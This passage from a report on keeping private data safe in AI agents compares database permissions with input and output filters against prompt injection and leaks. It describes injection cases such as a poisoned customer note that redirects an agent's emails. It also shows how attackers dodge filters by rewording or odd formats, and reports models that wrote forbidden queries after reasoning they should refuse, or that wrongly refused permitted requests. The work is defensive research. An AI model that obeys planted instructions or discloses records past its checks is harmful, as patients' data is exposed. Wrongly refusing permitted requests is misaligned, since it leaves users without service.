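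On the other hand, many violations would disclose nothing. In an average run on BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations. In about 126 of them, it used only columns that the role could see, so it answered a question it should have refused, and the answer was probably wrong. It referenced a forbidden column in about 69 cases, or 4.5% of all requests. That rate is more relevant to an operator worried about disclosure, and it is still far too high for a clinic that handles thousands of requests a day.

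The users in this test asked ordinary questions that their roles did not permit, and nobody tried to trick the model. A determined attacker would probably get restricted data more often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate is weaker protection than a rule that the database applies every time.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. With DeepSeek's coder model, the violation rate on BIRD fell from 49.9% to 40.1%. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, and the model used forbidden columns about twice as often, apparently by guessing their names. Training on examples of refusal cut the violation rate of Llama 3 SQLCoder on Spider from about 50% to under 6%, but the model then wrongly refused 20% of all requests, up from none.

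Fei and colleagues also report that Snowflake R1 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, often reasoned that it should refuse a request and then wrote a forbidden query anyway. In the example they print, a user asked to mark some audit records as overdue, which the user's role did not allow. The model reasoned that this required changing the records, then wrote a query that only read them. The example is a weak illustration because the printed reasoning never mentions the role's permissions, and the researchers don't say how often the pattern occurred. Still, the finding suggests that an operator can't treat sound reasoning in a log as proof that the query was sound.

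A small test of row-level rules, using 298 pairs from five Spider databases, came closest to the clinic's situation. GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2% of requests but wrongly refused 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated them in 2.8% and wrongly refused 9.9%. DeepSeek's coder model violated them in half of requests.

An earlier paper, *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a second model could catch the first one's mistakes. It compared three designs on versions of Spider and BIRD with four roles for each database: a single model that decided whether to answer, a pair in which one model wrote the query and the other checked it against the access policy, and a model trained to follow access rules. On BIRD, the researchers grouped the policies by length, with group averages ranging from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters, and counted false permits,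 the requests that a system allowed against the policy.

| Design | Short policies | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini decides alone | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini writes, a second copy checks | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B after training | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The checker helped with short policies but did harm with long ones. These percentages appear to be shares of all requests, judging by the other accuracy figures for the two GPT-4o-mini designs. If so, the checker allowed slightly more than half of the forbidden requests under the longest policies. All the models were small or are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of length is more worrying, because large organisations have long access rules.

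The policies given to the models were lists of GRANT statements, the same SQL commands that an administrator uses to set permissions. A database could have executed those lists and applied them exactly, whether they were 2,700 characters long or 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the query anyway. Software that looks for SQL in the model's reply and runs it would have run that query, but the query would have failed if database permissions had been in place.

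Neither group proposes to replace database permissions with a model's judgement. A model given the rules is still useful because it can explain to a patient why it can't answer, or find a permitted way to answer, where the database would only return an error. With the permissions in place, the model's mistakes inconvenience the user but don't expose anyone's records.

### Limits of a correct set of rules

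Even when a database enforces the right rules for the right person, data can still leak in several ways. One is that a user can pass on data she is entitled to see. For example, a doctor is allowed to read her patient's diagnosis, so the database returns it to her agent. A planted instruction could then make the agent email the diagnosis to the patient's employer. The database can't stop this, because the query was legitimate and the email doesn't go through the database. Preventing it requires controls that still apply to the data after it leaves the database.

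Some agents also need broad access to do their job. A receptionist's agent has to search every patient's appointments, and a payroll agent has to read every salary. The row policy has to allow these agents to read every row, so an attacker who controls one gets the whole table. The operator can still withhold columns, so that the receptionist's agent sees times and names but no diagnoses, and can restrict the agent to looking up one patient at a time. The ServiceNow agents had broad access because they ran with the administrator's privileges, so a row policy based on her identity would still have returned the restricted ticket.

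Access policies and parameterised queries do not stop indirect prompt injection. If a patient's referral letter contains an injection, the access policy still lets it through because the patient may read their own record. A parameterised query treats the malicious text as a value, so the database stores it safely and returns it unchanged, and the injection causes harm when the model reads it.

A user who can run arbitrary queries may also learn something about rows she can't see. Microsoft warned in 2016 that row-level security assumes an application controls which queries a user can run, and that people with free access to the database may be able to infer that hidden rows exist. An agent that writes its own SQL gives its users close to that level of access. PostgreSQL, for example, ignores row policies when it checks that a value is unique. If the agent could add patients, and an attacker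 had it add one with the number 4712, the resulting error would reveal that the number was taken. A taken patient number discloses little, but the same error would disclose a diagnosis if the table listed people in addiction treatment and the unique value was an email address. This is a reason to combine row-level security with a read-only account and an allow-list, even though row-level security alone stopped the manipulated query in the example.

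The hardest leak to prevent comes from figures the user is allowed to see. Suppose an employer lets staff ask its agent for average salaries but not for anyone's individual pay. With row-level security alone, an average would cover only the asker's own salary, so the operator provides a view or function that can read the whole table but returns only averages. An employee asks for the mean salary of a team of ten and gets 52,000. She then asks for the mean of the nine who joined before this year and gets 50,000. The ten earn 520,000 in total and the nine earn 450,000, so the newest member earns 70,000.

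Both queries were permitted, and neither returned an individual's salary. A rule that refuses averages over fewer than five people would have allowed both. Rounding each average to the nearest thousand helps somewhat. The ten could then earn between 515,000 and 525,000 in total and the nine between 445,500 and 454,500, so the newcomer's salary could be anywhere from 60,500 to 79,500. The employee could narrow that range by asking about other groups. Fei and colleagues' benchmark excludes inference, such as when a user who may not see salaries can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked. Role permissions control whether a query may use a column, so they cannot express a rule about what two permitted answers reveal together.

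## What do input filters catch?

Database rules can't stop a prompt injection in a patient's own referral letter, but an input filter might. Operators can filter what the user sends to the model, what tools return to it, or both.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The simplest filter searches text for typical attack phrases, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, and blocks any text that matches. Attackers can avoid it by rewording. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses such a filter as a baseline, with patterns for override commands, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play and encoded text. In the main test it raised no false alarms, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts, many of them about security, it flagged 337. An innocent user can trigger a pattern just by mentioning the subject it covers.

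A trained classifier is a small neural network that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Both versions averaged under 50 milliseconds per text in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from harmless text in its training data, which may be the intent to give the model orders or only the phrases and formats used in those attacks.

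An operator can also ask a second language model to review the text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave a reviewer model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the reviewer's answer would begin with "Yes" instead of "No". A reviewer can compare the text with the task, which most small classifiers can't do. But it is slow, and GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds per text in Lan and colleagues' test. An injection can also target the reviewer as well as the agent, because the reviewer reads the attacker's words.

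A probe, like those in Ye and colleagues' study of role tags, reads the activations of the agent's own model, which are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

`score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ`

If the score reaches the threshold, the software stops the model before it replies. This takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway (*GateWatch*, 2026). The probe can also refer doubtful cases to another model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers accepted their probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the 8% of cases in between to a second language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. Operators who rent a model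 through an API usually can't read its activations, so they depend on the provider to run a probe.

### A harmless message and a poisoned record

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that uses Salesforce, a system for customer records. A salesperson asks the agent to update a customer's note and email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has added a line to the note that looks like a routine administrative entry and gives a different address for summaries. The agent reads the note and emails the summary to the attacker.

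A filter on the user's message would have checked only the salesperson's request, which was legitimate. The attacker's line entered the context window later, from Salesforce, and bypassed the filter, so a lower threshold or a better classifier would not have helped. Enkrypt AI's scheduler had the same gap.

To catch a harmful line in a tool result, the operator has to screen every result before the model reads it. However, a filter trained on chat may handle tool results badly, because they are often records, lists or short confirmations that don't look much like chat messages.

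### Attacks through business software

AgentRedBench tests agents on 215 scenarios like the Salesforce one. They cover simulated versions of 24 business products, including Gmail, Slack and the personnel system BambooHR. In each scenario, an honest user makes a slightly vague request and an attacker controls some of the content the agent reads. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new attack for each run and had up to five attempts, with feedback from a judge after each failure.

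Three kinds of attack worked: adding a link to the attacker's site to the agent's reply, changing a message's recipient, and changing its content. Attacks that tried to make the agent fill in extra fields or use an extra tool succeeded at most 2% of the time because the user had explicitly ruled those actions out. Without a guard, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development, so they treat these rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models.

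AgentRedGuard is a classifier with 142 million parameters, trained on 660 tool results that contained attacks and 3,070 harmless ones. The main test used four products that were left out of the attack training data. AgentRedGuard caught 99.2% of 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 harmless results. ProtectAI's open classifier caught 9.8% of the same attacks and flagged 13.6% of the harmless results. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two language models trained to moderate chat, each caught at most 1.5%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught none.

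The comparison shows that a filter can do well on chat but fail on tool results. It is weaker evidence of how AgentRedGuard would perform elsewhere, because AgentRedGuard's developers also designed the attacks. Claude models wrote both the training attacks and the 133 test attacks. Detection fell to 85.5% on attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

Dingeto and Leeney also suggest that a small classifier can recognise these attacks by surface features, such as audit-log labels and governance footers. They drew the 110 harmless results from runs without footers. A company whose genuine records carry such footers might therefore see more false alarms.

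Switching on the guard cut the attack success rate on three models from 86–88% to about 11%. The test covered only scenarios in which an attack on the model had already succeeded, and it used static attacks, replaying the same text with and without the guard.

### Independent tests of released classifiers

Liu, a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested 15 released detectors and two language models as reviewers, none of them Liu's own product. Liu first collected tool results that were certain to be harmless by running the correct tool calls, which the benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench list for each task, on clean data without any language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and counted any result that changed as injected.

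The first two columns of figures below use each filter's default threshold. The other three give the share of attacks caught after Liu set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless texts. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
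|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as reviewer | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

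Some popular filters would make an agent almost unusable. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change. A task usually needs several tool results, and one false alarm can stop it, so the share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged. ProtectAI's classifier flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so a test on emails would not have revealed the problem.

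A filter's high score on one benchmark does little to predict its score on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, and its training data included 1,116 texts from that benchmark. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs' detector, which led on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the attacks in the test. An operator can easily repeat the part of Liu's method that tests harmless inputs, by running the agent's own tool calls on clean data and counting the false alarms.

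The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught about 61% of the attacks on both agent benchmarks but none in AgentRedBench. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap. The attacks also differed, since AgentDojo's give the model explicit commands while AgentRedBench's imitate routine business notes. Liu considers even the better figures upper bounds because the attacks were static.

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 on 41,981 attacks, most of them from BIPIA, and 5,630 harmless texts. At the default threshold, they missed 91% and 93% of the attacks. GPT-5.5 missed 17% and flagged 13% of the harmless texts. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, no filter caught more than 12.5% of the attacks. Many of the harmless texts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms.

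The eBay group also tried sending uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send on about 92% of all texts, and it still blocked more than 40% of the harmless ones. Many of those blocks occurred because the researchers had made the reviewer extremely strict. Sending on uncertain cases works only if a filter gives uncertain scores to the texts it misjudges. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%, so the system had to send on many texts scored as safe to catch them.

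### A probe for inappropriate requests

A request for private data need not contain an injection. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for information that the person asking should not have. In its main benchmark, an agent has a person's profile and talks to someone in an insurance role, who is entitled to only some of the details.

On single requests, the probe caught every attack and blocked no harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 also caught every attack, but it blocked 76% of the harmless requests even though it had been given the privacy rules. These results cover 16,000 cases, made by combining only 80 prompts with 200 profiles. Das and Fioretto ensured that no prompt-profile pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles. The probe may therefore have recognised prompts from its training.

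For longer conversations, NeuroFilter measures how the activations change after each message, scores each change with learned weights, and adds up the scores. The intermediate values cancel out in the sum, so the total depends only on how far the activations have moved since the start. A conversation can exceed the threshold even if no single message looks hostile.

In the multi-turn test on Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe caught every attack. Its reported false block rate of 0.05% is hard to interpret because the test had at most 80 harmless conversations, so a single false block would put the rate above 1%. Against attack styles absent from training, the probe on one model needed up to seven turns to flag every hostile conversation, which is too late if the agent discloses the data on the third turn.

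A probe for one setting may be of little use in another. The weights learned for insurance and for appointment scheduling had almost nothing in common. A general probe for harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance data, where guessing would score about 50%. The clinic would need a probe trained on its own rules, and would probably have to retrain it whenever the model changed, because accuracy fell after fine-tuning. The probe would add almost no delay. NeuroFilter added 0.06 milliseconds per message, compared with 379 for Llama Guard.

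### Harmful requests and private data

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of a written answer. They put it in front of a small Qwen model and sent 720 prompts that two benchmarks label as harmful and 250 that look alarming but are safe. The Qwen model answered 527 of the harmful prompts without Jev and 17 with it.

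Jev also blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts, including one asking what suicide is, which a clinic's agent should be able to handle. The scoring software counted three more safe prompts as refused by the model itself, as it had without the filter, but it misread a harmless answer as one of those refusals.

These prompts asked for help with things like violence and hacking, so the fall from 527 to 17 does not measure protection against data theft. Jev judged whether a prompt was harmful, and a request for someone's appointment time is not harmful in that sense. "Answered" is also a loose measure, because it means only that the reply contained no typical refusal phrase. Of 40 sampled answers given to harmful prompts without the filter, six were safe.

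In the study, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 reduced the share of safe prompts the system refused from 10.8% to 4.0%, but increased the share of harmful prompts it answered from 2.4% to 4.6%. The researchers also used part of the data to choose a threshold that would refuse at most 10% of safe prompts. On the rest of the data, the system refused 14% of them.

### A thousand false alarms for 95 real ones

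Suppose the clinic's agent receives 100,000 legitimate requests and 100 attacks a day. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests would block 95 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests. Only about one in 12 blocked requests would be an attack, because legitimate requests outnumber attacks by a thousand to one.

The operator can raise or lower the threshold. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two show what a lower and a higher threshold might do. All the rates are invented for illustration.

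| Threshold | Attacks detected | False block rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed attacks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 99 | 5,000 | 1 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 1,000 | 5 | 9% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 30 | 41% |

If the software blocks every flagged request, it turns away 1,000 patients a day at the middle setting. If staff spend two minutes reviewing each alarm instead, the reviews take more than 36 hours of work a day. The best setting depends on what a missed attack could disclose. The operator can tolerate more misses if the database limits each patient to her own row than if the agent can read the whole table.

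A false block rate of 1% is realistic. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 harmless prompts from a general benchmark, or 1.4%. Small tests can't establish a much lower rate. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts would block none in a sample of 110 about one time in three, so AgentRedGuard's perfect result doesn't rule out a thousand false blocks a day at this volume.

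Input filters can block many harmless prompts, and adjusting the threshold may not fix this. Shire and Kim trained a classifier that did almost perfectly on their main test, but at the default threshold it blocked 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics taken from public collections. Most of these mistakes scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks, and no threshold brought the rate below 10% while keeping overall performance high. The rate of mistakes also seems to depend on the subject. A simpler model from the same study flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but a quarter of the legal ones, so a clinic might have less trouble than a law firm.

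### Polite requests from impostors

Suppose an impostor messages the clinic as Ben Cole, apologises for losing a letter and asks when his next appointment is. The real Ben might send an identical message. A filter that reads only the text must give both messages the same score, so any threshold that blocks the impostor also blocks Ben. For such messages, the detection rate equals the false block rate.

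An input filter may catch an impostor who makes an exaggerated claim, such as being the hospital director in an emergency, but an impostor's modest request contains nothing for it to detect.

NeuroFilter comes closest to addressing this, because it checks for requests that are inappropriate for the person's role. But Das and Fioretto assume that the agent knows the role or can infer it. If the agent infers the role from the conversation, an impostor can pose as the treating doctor, for example, and a request for a diagnosis will then look appropriate.

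The requester's identity therefore has to come from outside the text, such as from a login or a code sent to the phone number on file. A filter could use that information too, but once the software has identified the requester, a row-level policy can restrict them to the records they are allowed to see, with no need to estimate a probability.

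## What do output filters catch?

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can search for the sensitive data itself. The impostor's polite request for Ben Cole's next appointment contained nothing for an input filter to detect, but the reply contains Ben's name and a date, which an output filter can find. The filter still can't determine from the text alone whether the reader is Ben.

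### Finding numbers and names

The simplest detectors look for text that matches the form of an identifier. A US Social Security number, for example, has three digits, then two, then four. A support ticket numbered 123-45-6789 has the same form, so the detector flags it too.

Some identifiers include a check digit, which rules out most accidental matches. To check a payment card number, software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the total is 30, so it passes. About one random number in ten passes too, so many detectors also look for a nearby word such as "card".

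Names and addresses have no fixed form, so detectors find them by named-entity recognition. A trained model labels words by their context, which lets it distinguish a patient named Rose from the flower. Presidio, a free tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines this method with pattern matching. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer free model, looks for eight kinds of data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

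*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter's recall, the share of personal data it finds, is 98% on synthetic text in six languages. In an outside test, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) measured 82% on synthetic medical text. Presidio's results vary even more across three studies: *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested detectors on unfamiliar data, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), and *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several public datasets.

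| Detector | Text | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic, six languages | 98% | 94–97% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | Medical | 82% | 32% | Uppala |
| GPT-4o | Medical | 95% | about 56% (calculated) | Uppala |
| A Qwen model | Unfamiliar data | 79% | 92% | *Mind the Gap* |
| Presidio | Unfamiliar data | 78% | 74% | *Mind the Gap* |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 75% | 25% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
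| Presidio | Merged datasets | 13% | 15% | *PIIBench* |

Some of this spread comes from the text. In the tutoring sessions, Presidio flagged numbers in maths problems as identifiers. Much of the rest comes from scoring. PIIBench counts a finding only if its type and exact start and end are right, while OpenAI's 98% counts tokens, so a detector gets credit for finding part of a name. Uppala's medical benchmark treats only details about the text's author as personal data. A detector that correctly finds someone else's name therefore loses precision, as de Bourcy and colleagues point out, so the 32% exaggerates the false alarms.

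Detection also varies widely between kinds of data, which an overall rate doesn't show. In *Mind the Gap*, Presidio found every Social Security number, while the Qwen model missed 22% of names on unfamiliar data. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on customer-support messages using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.98 for email addresses, 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses.

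### The same output, scored at 92% and 24%

The definition of personal data can change a result more than the detector does. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) tested a detector they had built at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given type of identifier in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At the clinic's 100,000 messages a day, that rate would allow up to 100 false alarms a day for each type.

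On one benchmark, Cisco's detector found 92% of Social Security numbers when scored against Hsu and Berlin's labels, but 24% when the same output was scored against the original labels. Many of the original labels were for numbers that nothing in the text identified. For example, one code was labelled "passport number" although the sentence only told someone to bring it. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data to require a clue in the text to what each number was, which also helps a detector trained on the same definition. Two language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones about 70% of the time, so some of the original labels were probably right.

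Detection also varied by language. The comparison covered three kinds of number and used only examples where both sets of labels agreed. Cisco's detector found all of these numbers in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. A competing NVIDIA model found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi.

A detector can also find an identifier but give it the wrong type. One competitor labelled a German credit card number as a phone number. If the operator blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers, that card number gets through.

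### Comparing the reply with the records

The detectors described so far search for anything that looks like personal data. An agent's operator can also build a filter that searches the reply for values the database has just returned and checks whose they are. If Ana is logged in, the filter can block another patient's phone number and let her own through.

This method misses data that the model has changed. A birth date stored as 1984-03-09 may come out as "9 March" or as an age. The software can convert dates and phone numbers to a standard form before it compares them, but it can't easily do the same for a translated diagnosis. The method will also find accidental matches. For example, "asthma" may appear both in Ben's record and in a general answer about inhalers.

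Planted markers give fewer false alarms. The operator adds a fictitious patient with a unique name or number to the patient table. No legitimate reply should contain that value, so its appearance is strong evidence of a leak. A marker can expose the extraction of the whole table, but not a reply that discloses only one real patient's row.

### Personal facts without identifiers

An output filter that reads only the agent's reply can miss a disclosure that depends on the question. If someone asks whether Ben Cole has diabetes and the agent answers "Yes", the reply contains no name, number or medical term for the filter to detect. A reply can also imply a diagnosis without naming it, for example by confirming Ben's appointment at the diabetes clinic.

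Privacy Filter has eight categories for details that identify a person, but none for diagnoses. It is therefore better suited to removing names from documents than to protecting a patient whose name the user has already typed. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages and separately scored sensitive data, which included health, religion, criminal offences and birth dates. Presidio found 7% of the sensitive data, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of partial details, such as initials or the last digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%, respectively. The boundary of the sensitive group is uncertain, because human annotators often disagreed about how sensitive an item was.

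A language model can judge whether a disclosure fits its context. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a diagnosis may go from a patient's record to her doctor but not to her employer. The model therefore needs the text's purpose and the recipient's identity as inputs, with the identity taken from the login.

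El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, compared several of these methods on 1,000 labelled passages from agents' work.

| Method | Recall | Precision | False alarms on clean passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18.0% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Judge model | 92.6% | 94.1% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

The last two false alarm rates can't both be right. If an alarm from any method counts, adding methods can't reduce the number of false alarms. Elsewhere the researchers give 4.8% for the judge alone. Even at that rate, the judge would stop 4,800 of every 100,000 clean replies.

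Pattern matching did badly because the models usually paraphrased. For example, they wrote that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code, or that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of stating the amount. The researchers classified 82% of leaks as paraphrases, though their breakdown covers only 226 leaks.

Exact matching did much better in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read 200 outputs from attacks on agents and found useful private information in 100 of them. Exact matching had caught 88 of those 100. The attacks were designed to extract stored content, so the agents often copied it word for word. An operator who tests a filter only against such attacks will overestimate how well it catches leaks that an agent phrases in its own words.

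### Redacting and blocking

When a filter finds personal data, the software can redact it, by removing or masking each item and sending the rest, or block the whole reply. The unprotected version of Enkrypt AI's scheduler disclosed 100 Social Security numbers in one reply. If a filter detected each number independently with a probability of 95%, redaction would miss five of them on average, but blocking would almost certainly stop the reply because it requires only one detection.

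Redaction succeeds only if the filter finds all 100. The chance that at least one remains is

`1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994`

or 99.4%, and on average five remain. A rule that blocks the reply on any detection fails only if the filter misses all 100, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰⁰.

| Identifiers in the reply | At least one remains after redaction | The reply passes a blocking rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
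| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 100 | 99.4% | less than 1 in 10¹³⁰ |

Blocking is much better than redaction at preventing the disclosure of a whole table, but no better at preventing the disclosure of a single number. Blocking also works when a detector marks the boundaries of sensitive data imprecisely. If the detector finds only three of the four groups of digits in a card number, redaction leaves the fourth in the reply, while a partial match is enough for a blocking rule to stop the whole reply.

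False alarms are more disruptive when a filter blocks whole replies than when it redacts single items. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and an ordinary reply contains 20 of them, such as dates and doctors' names. Redaction would remove an occasional word, while blocking every reply that contains a flagged item would stop about 18% of these replies.

The clinic can't block every reply that contains personal data, because Ana's own appointment is personal data. It could exempt values from her own record, or block only replies that contain data on more than one patient. The second rule is easy to apply and would stop the agent from disclosing a table, but it would let an impostor read Ben's record. Redaction would help little there, because if the filter removes only Ben's name, an impostor who asked about him still knows whom the answer describes.

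### Misses with a common cause

The tiny probabilities in the table depend on misses being independent. Another filter could also find 95% of identifiers on average, but find all of them in 95 replies out of 100 and none in the other five, because those five use a format it can't read. The blocking rule would then let 5% of replies through, each with all 100 numbers, and redaction would remove nothing from them. An attacker who discovers the format can ask for it every time, which may raise the 5% to nearly 100%.

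De Bourcy and colleagues measured how far unusual formats reduce Privacy Filter's recall. In short English examples, the filter found 86% of the personal data when a clue such as "my phone number is" came first, 71% when the clue came afterwards and 58% with no clue. For phone numbers alone, recall fell from 92% to 32%. A reply that lists bare numbers gives few such clues. In separate tests, recall was 63% with odd spacing and 67% with digits written as words, but the filter still found 98% of email addresses in which words or brackets replaced the dots and @ signs.

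These are averages over separate examples, so they don't show whether the filter would miss every number in one long reply. In a list of 100 numbers, the misses would probably cluster, because every number has the same format and often the same language. If misses in an odd format were independent, a blocking rule would stop such a list even at 63% recall.

Software can undo some disguises before it checks the text, for example by removing spaces or converting number words to digits. This works only for disguises the developers expected.

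### Other ways out

A filter on the final reply, the control that Enkrypt AI ranked first, covers only one of the routes by which data can leave an agent. Even there, a filter that checks only the visible words will miss data carried in a link's web address. The model also writes tool arguments, such as the body of an email or the terms of a web search. It may send messages to other agents, save notes to memory for later sessions and create files, and the surrounding software may copy all of this into logs.

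El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation. While doing the task, it had also sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, which only had to verify something.

The study measured how common leaks are in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a store of sensitive fields, usually about 29, of which the task requires only a few, usually three. Half of the scenarios involve no attack. Five models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 valid runs. A run counted as a leak if at least one field the task didn't require appeared in the text.

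| Where the text appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, pair of agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, pair | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents, pair | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the pair's final output was clean but a message or the memory contained a leak. A check on the output alone would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this result when they write that such checks miss 41.7% of violations, because that figure is a share of all runs, including those without leaks.

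In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on the final output cut output leaks from 48% to 1%. Leaks inside the system stayed at 31% because the filter did not check internal messages.

A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, also covered tool arguments and logs. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the logs contained it even more often. Data sent to outside tools should worry an operator more than messages between agents, because another company may receive it.

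### Does internal sharing count as a leak?

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from a breach of confidentiality, in which the data reaches someone not entitled to it. Their benchmark mainly measures breaches of policy. They acknowledge that the 68.8% figure is not a disclosure rate, because the two agents belong to one system and in most runs no outsider read their messages.

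Data sharing between agents is worth measuring because HIPAA's minimum necessary standard and Article 25 of the GDPR limit internal use as well as disclosure. The shared data may also end up in logs that many employees can read or, as in the ServiceNow case, in a field that an attacker can open.

But the measure is strict. It counts a run the same whether the coordinator passes on one unnecessary field or a full medical record. If both agents are allowed to read the whole record, the extra field gives the second agent only information it could already obtain. Even the 27.2% for final outputs isn't all disclosure, because a reply that tells a patient her own birth date when she asked only for an appointment time would count.

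Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how often agents share too much in ordinary work. This is a real problem for data protection, but the results provide little evidence of how often an attacker succeeds.

All five models date from 2024, and their leak rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% and 96.2%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to current models. The finding that messages leaked more than outputs is more reliable, since it held for every model and in all four fields of work.

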